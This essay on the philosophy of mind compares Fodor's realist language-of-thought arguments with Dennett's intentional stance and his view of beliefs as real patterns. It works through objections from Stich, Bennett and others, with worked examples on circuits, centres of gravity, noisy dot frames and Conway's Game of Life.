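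In Fodor's example, a stranger says on the telephone that he will be at your airport on the 3 p.m. flight. You infer what he intends from the sounds he makes, and from that where he will be, and you are usually right. Mechanics is no help in predicting where his body will be that day, and the best method is to ask him. We also can't easily describe what happened without psychology. Fodor argued that even "word" is a psychological category, because the utterances of a word share no acoustic property that other sounds lack. He remarked in 1987 that nobody could build a typewriter that takes dictation. Engineers have since built such machines, but largely by training them on transcripts that people made, so human listeners still supplied the category.

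Some philosophers deny that the generalisations predict anything. They object that "people who say they will come do come, other things being equal" may mean only that people come unless they don't. Fodor replied that geology has generalisations of the same kind. A meandering river erodes its outside bank, other things being equal, but not if it freezes or somebody builds a dam. Geologists can't list all the exceptions in the vocabulary of geology, but the generalisation is still informative. Similarly, neurologists can explain some exceptions that folk psychology can't, such as a man failing to recognise his friends after a stroke.

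A better reply to the argument accepts the first two premises and denies the third. Engineers often simplify calculations by treating a complicated circuit as a single resistor. Two 4-ohm resistors in parallel behave like one of 2 ohms, so a 12-volt battery will drive 6 amps through the pair. This prediction is right even though the circuit contains no 2-ohm component. Similarly, ascribing one belief to the woman might summarise the joint effect of many processes in her brain, none of which is the belief that it will rain.

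The success of folk psychology shows that its generalisations aren't empty and that ascriptions of beliefs and desires track something about people, but it doesn't show that each ascription picks out a separate state. To show that, realists need evidence about what happens between, for example, a person hearing the forecast and taking an umbrella. Predictions about those intermediate steps could differ depending on whether the ascriptions summarise the person's overall state or list its real components.

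### The argument from productivity

Fodor's other arguments concern the range of things people can think. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, trace the argument from productivity to his 1975 book. Its first two premises are that people can, in principle, think infinitely many different thoughts and that their brains are finite. The third is that a finite system can do this only if it builds complex representations out of simpler ones by rules it can apply repeatedly. It follows that mental representations have parts.

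With ten names and five verbs such as "loves", one can form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 simple thoughts like "John loves Mary". Joining any two of these with "and" gives 500 × 500 = 250,000 more, and one can then join those. A brain that stored each thought as a separate, unstructured item would soon run out of room.

Critics deny the first premise, since nobody actually thinks infinitely many thoughts. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, pointed out that people can hardly understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", even though a rule for putting one clause inside another allows it. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences overload memory. People easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which a dog chases a cat that has eaten a rat, although its sentences also have clauses inside clauses. They also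 cope better with hard sentences when they have more time or pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit is their memory rather than their knowledge of the language.

Treating a limited performance as the product of an unlimited ability is a choice about how to idealise. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that no argument in advance could settle that choice, and they were prepared to set it aside. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on the ability being unlimited. People understand a very large number of sentences they have never met before, and it is hard to see how they could have stored a separate representation for each.

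### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred an argument that makes no claim about infinity:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and most other thoughts come in related groups of this kind.
2. To think something is to have a mental representation of it.
3. The best explanation of the pattern is that related representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

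Fodor and Pylyshyn compared this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist might memorise the English for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps, and if understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, their thoughts can't have them either. Similarly, an animal without systematic thought might learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, yet be unable to learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that animals don't often have such gaps, though they allowed for exceptions, such as a special response to the shape of a predator. They offered no experiment to support this claim.

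Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a network of the kind Rumelhart and McClelland proposed. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that researchers had already built networks with structured representations. But as *Systematicity redux* frames the challenge, a network that explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to a language of thought.

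Instrumentalists have a reply that doesn't depend on how networks work. We would hesitate to say that someone thinks John loves the girl if they couldn't understand the idea that the girl loves John, because they wouldn't seem to have grasped who loves whom. The first premise may then be partly a rule for ascribing thoughts, and we can't learn anything about the parts of the brain from such a rule. I think this reply weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

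People satisfy the rule over an enormous range of thoughts, and something in their brains must make this possible. The most likely explanation is that the brain uses some of the same resources for both thoughts about John and the girl. But it could do so without containing a separate symbol for every belief we ascribe to the person.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue in *The best game in town* (2023) that the language of thought has re-emerged across the cognitive sciences. A commentary, *The computational and the representational language-of-thought hypotheses* (2023), replies that they defend only the claim that mental representations have structure. The commentary accepts that claim but rejects Fodor's stronger one, that thinking is computation on symbols.

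### Realism without sentences in the head

A realist can reject the language of thought altogether. David Lewis held that a mental state is whatever occupies a certain causal role. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, quotes the recipe he gave in 1972, which is to collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states, stimuli and movements cause one another. We then replace the names of the mental states with variables. A tiny part of the result might read:

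There are states x and y such that hearing a forecast of rain tends to cause x, putting on good clothes tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause taking an umbrella.

If we write T(x, y) for the complete list of platitudes about the two states, the claim is ∃x ∃y T(x, y), where ∃ means "there is". The belief that it will rain is whatever state x is, and the desire to stay dry is whatever state y is. Lewis compared this to a detective who works out what part each of three conspirators, X, Y and Z, played in a murder, and only later learns who they are. Similarly, physiologists might discover which brain state is x. If nothing in the brain came close to fitting the list, there would be no such belief.

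For Lewis, beliefs are inner causes, but his account doesn't require them to have parts like those of a sentence. He even doubted that we should count them one by one. In "Reduction of Mind" (1994), he remarked that if we represent the world as a map does, "beliefs" is a bogus plural, like "the blues".

Some philosophers, including David Armstrong, have proposed that believing is a relation to a mental map. The psychologist Edward Tolman had already suggested in 1948 that rats find their way using inner maps. Behaviourists scorned the idea, but later evidence from behaviour and the brain won it wide support. A map can be accurate or inaccurate, and it can guide movement, so it satisfies at least the first two of Fodor's conditions. One can also rearrange its parts, so it can account for some productivity and systematicity. If the woman has such a map, her neighbour's "because" can still be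 right, even without a separate state for each belief, as long as she would have left the umbrella behind if her map had shown a dry afternoon and otherwise been much the same.

However, maps represent logical relations poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is "this map or that one". A map also can't easily represent the belief that if one singer cancels, either another will replace him or there will be no concert. Many cognitive scientists therefore think that people use several kinds of representation, and Fodor himself suggested that images might work alongside sentences.

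Robert Matthews, in *The Measure of Mind* (2007), questioned whether the form of a belief ascription is any guide to the form of the belief. "She believes that it will rain" seems to relate the woman to a proposition, and Fodor's theory supplies an inner symbol to match it. Matthews compared ascriptions with measurements. "The parcel weighs 5 kilograms" relates the parcel to a number, but the parcel doesn't contain that number. Numbers can represent weights because the relations among numbers match those among weights. If a parcel balances two others that weigh 2 and 3 kilograms, we assign it the number 5. Propositions might represent a person's states in a similar way, with logical relations among the propositions matching causal relations among the states. If we describe someone as believing that it will be wet and windy, she will usually also act as we expect of someone who believes that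 it will be wet. The state we describe can be real, and can cause what she does, without having separate parts for "wet" and "windy".

Instrumentalists can accept this comparison too. We also use a number to describe the resistance of a whole circuit, even though no component need have that resistance. So a realist who agrees with Matthews needs another reason to think that what we measure with propositions is a cause inside the person.

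## Dennett's case for beliefs as abstracta

Daniel Dennett thinks a belief is more like the resistance of a whole circuit than like one of the resistors in it. We calculate the circuit's resistance and use it to predict what will happen, but we don't expect to find it among the components. He came to this view by asking how people predict what a complicated system will do.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

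In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined someone playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. He described three strategies the player might use, which he called stances.

Using the physical stance, the player predicts the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. She could in principle trace the effects of every electrical input until the machine prints its reply, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

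From the design stance, the player ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that it will work as its designers intended. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions and arrive at the same move. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) gives the everyday example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But one has to return to the physical stance to predict what the clock will do when it is full of liquid helium.

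By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. A player's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to work out the most rational one, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance. Its predictions depend on the machine working as its designers intended and on their having designed it well, so they can fail because of a fault in the machine or a weakness in the program.

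Dennett thought the choice of stance was a practical matter. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict from the intentional stance. In 1971 he declined to say whether such a system really has beliefs. He wrote that the predictions would be the same whether people called what they ascribed to it "beliefs" or "Intentional whatnots". Ten years later he held that any system whose behaviour is reliably and abundantly predictable from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

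### How the intentional stance yields a prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett sets out the strategy in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that.

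Suppose a mouse can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right. If we ascribe to it beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid danger, we can predict that it will go right without knowing anything about its brain or how mice behave in mazes. But we have to assume that it can infer from "there is a cat on the left" and "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left" that it had better not go left. If the mouse might believe both premises and still walk up to the cat, ascribing the beliefs would not help us predict what it will do. Dennett therefore holds that anyone who ascribes beliefs must also assume some rationality.

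For step 2, Dennett gives a more definite rule, which is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. People in a crowded room could easily find out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but few care, so few believe anything about it. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. Someone may be wrong about the time of a train because he believes, truly, that Jones told him the time and that Jones is usually reliable. Dennett guesses that the rule covers more than nine-tenths of a person's beliefs, although he doubts that anyone could count them. For step 3, he starts from basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes will help satisfy them.

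The neighbour could have predicted the umbrella by the same steps. The woman has heard the forecast, rain matters to someone who is going out, and people generally prefer to be dry. The method seldom predicts one exact act. In a typical chess position, it narrows many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen sensible ones. We can't use it to predict which shares a trader will buy, but we may be able to predict with some confidence which ones he won't.

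### Three kinds of psychology

Dennett applied Reichenbach's terms to beliefs in a paper on how folk psychology is related to science. Dennett (1981), in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, distinguished three things that might go by the name of psychology:

- folk psychology, the everyday practice, which he thought useful but untidy and perhaps in places incoherent;
- intentional system theory, a tidier theory of what any system ought to believe, want and do, which resembles decision theory and game theory and makes no claims about what is inside the system;
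- sub-personal cognitive psychology, which studies the mechanisms inside a person that produce the behaviour.

Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, describes Dennett's plan as a two-stage reduction, from folk psychology to intentional system theory and from there to sub-personal cognitive psychology. Dennett compared the first stage with a proposal by the logician Alonzo Church. Mathematicians had an informal idea of an effective procedure, roughly one that a person could carry out mechanically. Church proposed to identify it with an exactly defined class of functions, those a Turing machine can compute. Nobody can prove that the two coincide, but mathematicians generally accept the proposal. Dennett hoped that intentional system theory would provide an equally exact replacement for the everyday notion of belief.

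The later stage is necessary because intentional system theory takes rationality for granted. In 1971 Dennett compared this to taking out a loan. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another has assumed that something in the brain can understand messages, and so has borrowed the intelligence he was supposed to explain. He repays the loan when he finds a mechanism that performs the same function without understanding anything.

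In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011, first published in 1981) quotes Dennett as classifying the beliefs and desires of folk psychology as abstracta, which Dennett glossed as "calculation-bound entities or logical constructs". Dennett assigned illata to sub-personal cognitive psychology. He was not entirely consistent, since in the same paper he also placed the ordinary notion of belief somewhere between abstracta and illata.

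An example that Stich takes from Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) shows how the division works. Engineers build two robots to behave like a woman called Mary. One, Ruth, has internal processes that match Mary's as closely as you like. The other, Sally, arrives at the same actions by a different method of computation, and may differ from Mary in her errors and response times. Someone who ascribes all of Mary's beliefs and desires to both robots will predict their actions equally well. Intentional system theory therefore treats Mary, Ruth and Sally alike, while a cognitive psychologist would want to distinguish Sally from the other two.

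According to Stich, Dennett wanted this independence partly for moral reasons. If believing that snow is white meant being in a particular type of brain state or running a particular program, scientists might discover that people share no such state or program, which would seem to show that nobody believes snow is white. People who have no beliefs or desires can hardly be responsible for what they do. If beliefs are abstracta of Dennett's kind, discoveries about the brain are very unlikely to show that people lack them.

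### The centre of gravity of two weights

Dennett's favourite comparison is with the centre of gravity, and a small calculation brings out what he meant by "calculation-bound". Take a rod 40 cm long, so light that we can ignore its weight, with a 2 kg weight at the left end and a 6 kg weight at the right end. If m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and x₁ and x₂ their distances from the left end, the distance of the centre of gravity from that end is:

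x = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂) / (m₁ + m₂) = (2 × 0 + 6 × 40) / (2 + 6) = 240 / 8 = 30 cm

So the rod will balance on a finger 30 cm from the left end. The smaller weight is then 30 cm from the finger and the larger one 10 cm from it, and their turning effects cancel because 2 × 30 = 6 × 10.

If we cut the rod open at that point, we find only more rod. If we slide the 2 kg weight to the 20 cm mark, the centre of gravity moves to (2 × 20 + 6 × 40) / 8 = 35 cm, but the weight hasn't pushed it there. Different arrangements can share a centre of gravity. Two 4 kg weights at 20 cm and 40 cm again give (80 + 160) / 8 = 30 cm. The centre of gravity has no further properties to discover, such as what it is made of, beyond those that follow from the calculation.

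Dennett thinks of beliefs in much the same way. What someone believes depends on facts about her situation, needs and behaviour, and people with very different brains can have the same belief. But the rule for working out what someone believes is much less definite. Everyone who puts the masses and distances into the formula gets 30 cm, whereas two careful interpreters may disagree about what a person ought to believe, and Dennett accepts that sometimes neither is wrong.

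Philosophers attacked Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity from opposite sides, as he noted in *Real Patterns*. Peter Smith took centres of gravity to be useful fictions. He argued that it is strictly false that the attraction between the Earth and the Moon involves two point masses, although the assumption is good enough for many calculations. He objected that Dennett must want beliefs to be more than useful fictions, since Dennett says that ascribing them reveals a real pattern in people's actions. Fred Dretske called himself a realist about centres of gravity. He pointed out that the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, but the resultant of all these forces acts through a single point.

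Smith and Dretske don't seem to disagree about the physics. One says that no force pulls only at the centre, the other says that the total force acts through it, and both can be true. Dennett hopefully concluded that the two criticisms cancel out, but he conceded that a less hopeful reader might want a better account of what makes an abstract object real. He defined a point as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. This point exists in whatever sense centres of gravity do, but nobody has any use for it. We take centres of gravity seriously because they help us to represent real forces, and Dennett thinks we should take beliefs just as seriously if they help us to represent something real about people.

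### A murder in Trafalgar Square

Dennett argues that beliefs are abstracta by telling a story about a murder, which Stich quotes. Jacques shoots Pierre dead in Trafalgar Square, and Sherlock arrests him on the spot. Tom reads about it in the *Times*, and Boris learns of it from *Pravda*. All four men now believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square. But their experiences have been very different, and none of them needs to have said that sentence to himself. If they share a belief without sharing an inner state, the belief can't be an inner state.

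Stich agrees that the four men are unlikely to be in exactly the same state, but he doesn't think they need to be in order to share a belief. On his account, to say that Boris believes something is to say that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it sincerely. How similar the states must be depends on why we are talking about him. For most purposes, Jacques and Boris are in similar enough states, even though only one of them fired a gun.

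This reply works only if the similarity concerns what is inside the men. Stich mentions one way the states might be alike, namely the inferences that people draw from them. For example, Tom and Boris would both infer that somebody has died in London. Dennett could accept that and say that it merely describes the pattern he has in mind. To defend realism with this reply, one would have to show that something inside each man leads him to draw these inferences, and that it is similar in all of them.

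The story also concerns a rather unusual belief. Tom presumably remembers something more detailed, such as that a man called Jacques shot a man called Pierre, and would work out the general statement only if someone asked. Fodor could treat this general belief like the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter, and leave it outside his theory. The story is good evidence that people can share a belief without storing the same sentence, but it is much weaker evidence about the detailed memories from which each of them would work out the answer.

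### The program that wanted its queen out early

Dennett's other main argument comes from a conversation with the designer of a chess program, which he reported in *Brainstorms*. The designer complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful because an opponent who accepts it can plan to chase the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from the way the whole program worked. If the designer's remark is true, a belief ascription can be true and yield good predictions even though no separate inner state corresponds to it.

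In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor replies that a machine can follow a rule without representing it. His theory requires explicit representations only of the things on which the machine performs its computations. A chess program has to represent actual and possible board positions because it works out its moves from them, but this one does not consult a rule about the queen. The thought about the queen therefore plays no part in the program's mental life, if it has one, and Fodor has no reason to expect a symbol for it.

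This reply succeeds as a defence of the language of thought, but it leaves Fodor with a choice. He can accept that the program thinks it should get its queen out early, in which case some true belief ascriptions don't name inner causes, or he can deny that it thinks this and say that the designer was describing a habit in the language of belief.

There is some reason to deny that the program thinks it should get its queen out early. A human player who thinks this can usually give a reason for it, may change her mind after a few heavy defeats, and may take the idea into account when she plans something new. The program can do none of this. But people also have habits that others describe as beliefs. A man who always arrives at the station an hour early may never have thought that his train would leave ahead of time, yet his family will say that he thinks it will. Dennett's example shows that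 such ascriptions are useful and that we make them easily. It can't show that beliefs a person can state, reason from and give up, such as the belief that it will rain, are no more present in her head than the rule about the queen was in the program.

### Are people rational enough?

Stich mainly objects that the intentional stance depicts people as far more rational than they are. A perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never hold contradictory ones. In one of Stich's examples, an astronaut puts his craft into a spin because he miscalculated the settings by hand. This is an ordinary explanation, but it makes no sense if we assume he never reasons badly. Desires raise the same problem. A man with a severe allergy to chocolate buys a bar and eats it, knowing he faces a week of painful hives. He plainly wanted the chocolate, but it is hard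 to see how he *ought* to have wanted it.

Dennett claimed in 1971 that when a prediction about someone's behavior fails, we first revise our view of what the person knows or wants. We say, for example, that he must not have heard or must not know English. We question whether he is rational only afterwards. Stich thinks this is wrong about familiar mistakes. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat.

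Stich finds two lines of defence in Dennett's writings, which he calls hard and soft. On the hard line, people are very nearly rational because natural selection favours creatures with true beliefs. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous, even if most are harmless.

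On the soft line, which *True Believers* seems to adopt, we start with perfect rationality and revise downwards as the evidence requires. Dennett had earlier been uneasy about building a fixed allowance for error into the theory. He compared it to adding a chess rule that counts a game as legal if it has no more than *k* illegal moves. He also thought that predictions of lapses, such as "he'll forget all about your knight", rest on rough generalisations about human weakness. If scientists made these generalisations rigorous, the predictions would become predictions from the design or physical stance. By the time of *Three Kinds* he was more willing to admit that people correct the ideal with what they have learned about one another, but he insisted that the ideal comes first.

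Stich would rather drop the ideal. In his view, we measure other people against ourselves. This explains why we easily understand a man who has miscalculated his bank balance, since we have all done it, and why other failures baffle us. Suppose an employee has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He is paying attention and sees the light flash, but it never occurs to him to order an evacuation. We would suspect a hidden motive before we believed that.

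Stich has the better account of everyday practice. A good teacher can predict which mistakes her pupils will make, and a theory of perfect reasoning doesn't help her do that. Stich also holds that beliefs are inner states that help to cause behaviour, but his examples don't show this. Dennett could replace the question "what would a perfect reasoner do?" with "what would someone like us do?" and still regard beliefs as products of the calculation.

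Stich has a further objection, which is more damaging to the comparison with centres of gravity. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there. He suspects that such questions have no clear meaning. If so, the second step of Dennett's strategy often has no definite result, but a thing that exists only as the result of a calculation requires the calculation to have a definite result. Dennett can reply that the answer is clear enough for the mouse and for the woman who has heard the forecast. In other cases, he has to accept that what a creature believes may be as unclear as what it ought to believe.

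### Does every interpreter need another interpreter?

In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only relative to the strategies somebody uses to explain and predict its behaviour. This seems to lead to a regress. If the woman has beliefs only because her neighbour interprets her, the neighbour must have beliefs about her, so somebody else must interpret him. Either the series of interpreters never ends, or it ends with someone who has beliefs without being interpreted. If it ends, Dennett's account is false of that last person, and there seems little reason to accept it for anyone else.

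Dennett could draw a reply from *True Believers*, where he says that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that it is an objective fact whether the stance would succeed if they did. So the woman needs no actual interpreter, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Likewise, the rod's centre of gravity was at 30 cm before anyone calculated it.

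Dennett also says that beings who observe, theorise and communicate can't avoid treating themselves as intentional systems. Letting each person be her own interpreter would not stop the regress, because she must already have beliefs about herself to interpret herself, so her having beliefs can't consist in self-interpretation. Appealing to what would happen if someone took the intentional stance is enough to stop the regress.

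Dennett's account remains circular. Interpreting and predicting are things thinkers do, so we can't use the account to explain belief to someone who has no notion of a thinker. One could leave out the interpreter and say that a system has beliefs if its behaviour matches what would be rational given certain beliefs and desires, but that still uses the notions it was supposed to explain. This would probably not trouble Dennett, because he never expected intentional system theory to explain how a physical thing can be intelligent, and left that to the people who study the mechanisms.

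### Usefulness and truth

False theories can be useful. Navigators who assume that the stars turn around a stationary Earth can still steer by them and reach port safely. Perhaps ascriptions of belief are also false but useful.

Dennett's initial answer is that the method has to give us predictions we couldn't easily have made without it. He imagines someone who says that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew it would, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit its behaviour.

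Robert Nozick argued the point by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone, and so would have no use for the intentional stance. His example raises the question of whether people have beliefs only from the point of view of creatures not intelligent enough to predict behavior this way.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. He could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. Unless the Martians know this, they have overlooked a regularity that exists whether or not anyone notices it. Dennett then imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Her husband is bringing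 his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human at once predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including how the car will slow down at a junction miles away. If he knew nothing of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to him.

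This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder, but it does not fully answer the charge that ascriptions of belief are useful but false. The navigators' assumption also captures a real regularity in how the stars appear to move, yet it is false because it is also a claim about the Earth. Whether an ascription of belief is true depends on how much the speaker is claiming. The pattern in the woman's behaviour makes the neighbour's claim true if he means only that her behaviour fits that pattern, but it is not enough if he is also making a claim about what is inside her.

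Stich thinks that people who ascribe beliefs do mean something about what goes on inside the believer, and he argues for this from one of Dennett's own concessions. Dennett allowed that we would be shaken to discover that some "people" were organic puppets that Martians controlled from a distance. Yet the puppets would still be just as predictable from the intentional stance. If predictability were all that mattered, Stich argues, the discovery shouldn't disturb us. Dennett could answer that the discovery would change the best predictions. Knowing what a Martian wants would help us predict what its puppet will do next, so the beliefs and desires we had ascribed to the puppet really belong to the Martian. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the causes of behaviour matter more than the example of Ruth and Sally suggested.

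Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, tries to say when ascribing beliefs and desires is more than a convenience. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That single trigger explains everything it does, and Bennett sees no justification for adding that it wants food. Another animal might go after food in many different ways, in response to many different signs. Its movements have no physical description in common, and neither do the signs. But in each episode there was, or seemed to be, something the animal could do to get food, and it did something of that kind. If only the notion of getting food unites the episodes, Bennett thinks we may ascribe beliefs and desires about food. He adds that Dennett often relies on this condition without ever making it part of his theory, and that it would spare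 him the embarrassment of ascribing beliefs to thermostats.

### Why Dennett regretted the word "instrumentalism"

Dennett had brought some of these objections on himself. In the late 1970s he called his view instrumentalism, and in *Brainstorms* he said that the states we ascribe could be "idealized fictions in an action-predicting, action-explaining calculus". Many readers naturally concluded that he thought ascriptions of belief were useful falsehoods.

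In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett called his use of the word "instrumentalism" a tactical error. It linked him with philosophers who treat all unobservable things as mere devices for prediction, whereas he was happy to be a realist about atoms and the mechanisms in people's heads. He had meant to contrast beliefs with such things, and he took the attitude to beliefs that a sensible realist takes to centres of gravity. The word also obscured his view that ascriptions of belief could be true.

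Bennett thinks that the word "stance" does similar harm, because it suggests that we may ascribe beliefs to anything whenever we like, and he urged Dennett to give it up as well. He also notes that Dennett's critics often ask whether beliefs and desires are real, when they could ask whether ascriptions of them are true. He suggests that the ascriptions may be sound even if the nouns "belief" and "desire" are misleading.

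## Real patterns and the test of compression

Bennett suggested that ascriptions of belief may be sound even if the noun "belief" misleads us, but this leaves open what makes them sound. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that they are sound because they describe a pattern in what people do. To explain when a pattern is real and not merely apparent, he starts with a much simpler case than human behavior.

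### Nine hundred dots

Dennett printed six small pictures, which he called frames, labelled A to F. Each has ten rows of 90 dots. A program printed each row by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so a perfect frame shows five black bars separated by white gaps, a pattern Dennett called bar code. Random noise then gave some dots the wrong colour. Frame D is almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25 per cent noise, but the bars are still visible. Frame F has so much noise that nobody can see any bars.

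Suppose someone wants to send a frame to a friend as a string of bits. She can go through the dots one at a time, writing 1 for black and 0 for white, which takes 900 bits. Dennett called this the bit map, and it works for every possible frame, including one with no pattern. For frame D she could instead say "bar code, except for dots 57, 88 …", which takes far fewer bits. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counted data as random if no description shorter than the bit map will reproduce them. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can think of it.

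Calling the frame "F" and sending only that letter would be cheating, because a fair system has to work for any frame the sender might have. There are so many possible frames that most of their names would have to be about 900 bits long.

If the sender describes bar code by stating the rule and listing the exceptions, the description passes the test only if it is shorter than the 900-bit bit map. Identifying one exception among 900 dots takes log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits, or about ten, so 90 exceptions take about as many bits as the bit map, even without the rule. If the rule takes 50 bits, this method no longer saves anything at about 85 exceptions, or 9.4 per cent noise. Frames A and C fail badly by this method, since each has 225 exceptions, which would take about 2,250 bits to list.

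There is a cheaper method. The sender and her friend can agree in advance on a numbered list of all the ways of choosing 225 dots out of 900. She then sends the rule, the number of exceptions and a position in that list. With an ideal code the exceptions cost about 900 × H(p) bits, where p is the share of dots with the wrong colour and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At 25 per cent noise, H(p) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811, and 900 × 0.811 ≈ 730 bits. The table compares the two methods, leaving out the small number of bits needed to state the rule.

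| Noise | Exceptions | Bits if we list each exception | Bits with an ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 5% | 45 | 450 | 258 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

With the ideal code, frames A and C pass the test easily. At 50 per cent noise the code saves nothing, because knowing the rule no longer helps to guess the colour of a dot. Dennett explained his test in terms of listing exceptions, and said that such a description of F would be only trivially longer than the bit map. That is true of an ideal code, but a list of 450 exceptions would be five times as long as the bit map. His verdicts on A, C and F hold only because the test allows any description, including more efficient ones than his list of exceptions.

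Often we don't want an exact copy. We may care only that a frame is bar code with 25 per cent noise, in which case A and C show the same pattern, or we may ignore the noise altogether. The neighbour who predicts that the woman will take her umbrella likewise ignores many details, such as which hand she will use.

### From cells to a chess player

Dennett used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to move from dots to people. The game takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off, and one rule updates every cell at each tick of time. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on is on at the next tick, and any other cell is off.

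Three cells in a horizontal row are on, and all the others are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it turns off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

Anyone who applies the rule carefully can predict every cell perfectly. This is the physical stance, and in the Life world it involves no noise and no hidden causes, but it is laborious. A glider is a group of five cells that recovers its shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. We could use the rule to find where it will be after 400 ticks, but we would have to count the neighbours of some 25 cells 400 times, or 10,000 counts in all. If we treat the glider as a single moving object, we need only divide 400 by 4 to learn that it will have moved 100 cells.

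A prediction about a glider can fail if something is in its way. Another configuration, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks, and stray debris can break either of them. Generalisations about gliders therefore need a clause such as "provided nothing interferes", but the rule for cells does not. Describing the grid in terms of gliders also introduces objects that move, since cells never do.

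Conway's rule allows someone to build a universal computer out of gliders, eaters and other parts. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre across, the screen would be three kilometres wide. The computer could run any chess program. A person who knew which streams of gliders stood for which symbols could predict it as a computer, without following the cells. If she also knew chess, she could look for the best move and predict which streams of gliders would announce it, instead of tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. But her predictions would fail whenever the program played badly, or if debris broke the machine mid-game.

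The savings are on a similar scale when we predict people from the intentional stance, as with the Martian and Mrs Gardner's telephone call.

Fodor can accept all of this. The chess player in the Life world works by manipulating symbols for board positions, and Fodor says people also think by manipulating symbols. The example still shows that statements about gliders and chess moves can be true of a world whose basic rule mentions neither.

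### What lies behind the pattern

Dennett thought that philosophers who disagree about beliefs mostly accept that folk psychology predicts well, but differ over what its success requires. He describes Fodor as holding that beliefs are real only if the pattern we dimly see in people's conduct also exists, in a purer form, in their brains. What looks like noise would then come from slips in performance and errors of observation. The frames were made in a similar way, by a program that produced perfect bars and then added noise.

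To show that a pattern can have a different origin, Dennett made another set of frames. He scattered black dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced centres. The program then repeatedly picked a random strip three dots high and gave the whole strip its majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although nothing in the process specified an edge. Dennett and Churchland suspect that beliefs seem sharp for a similar reason. The activity in the woman's brain may vary in many dimensions, but when someone asks her about the afternoon, she has to answer in words, and "It's going to rain" sounds definite.

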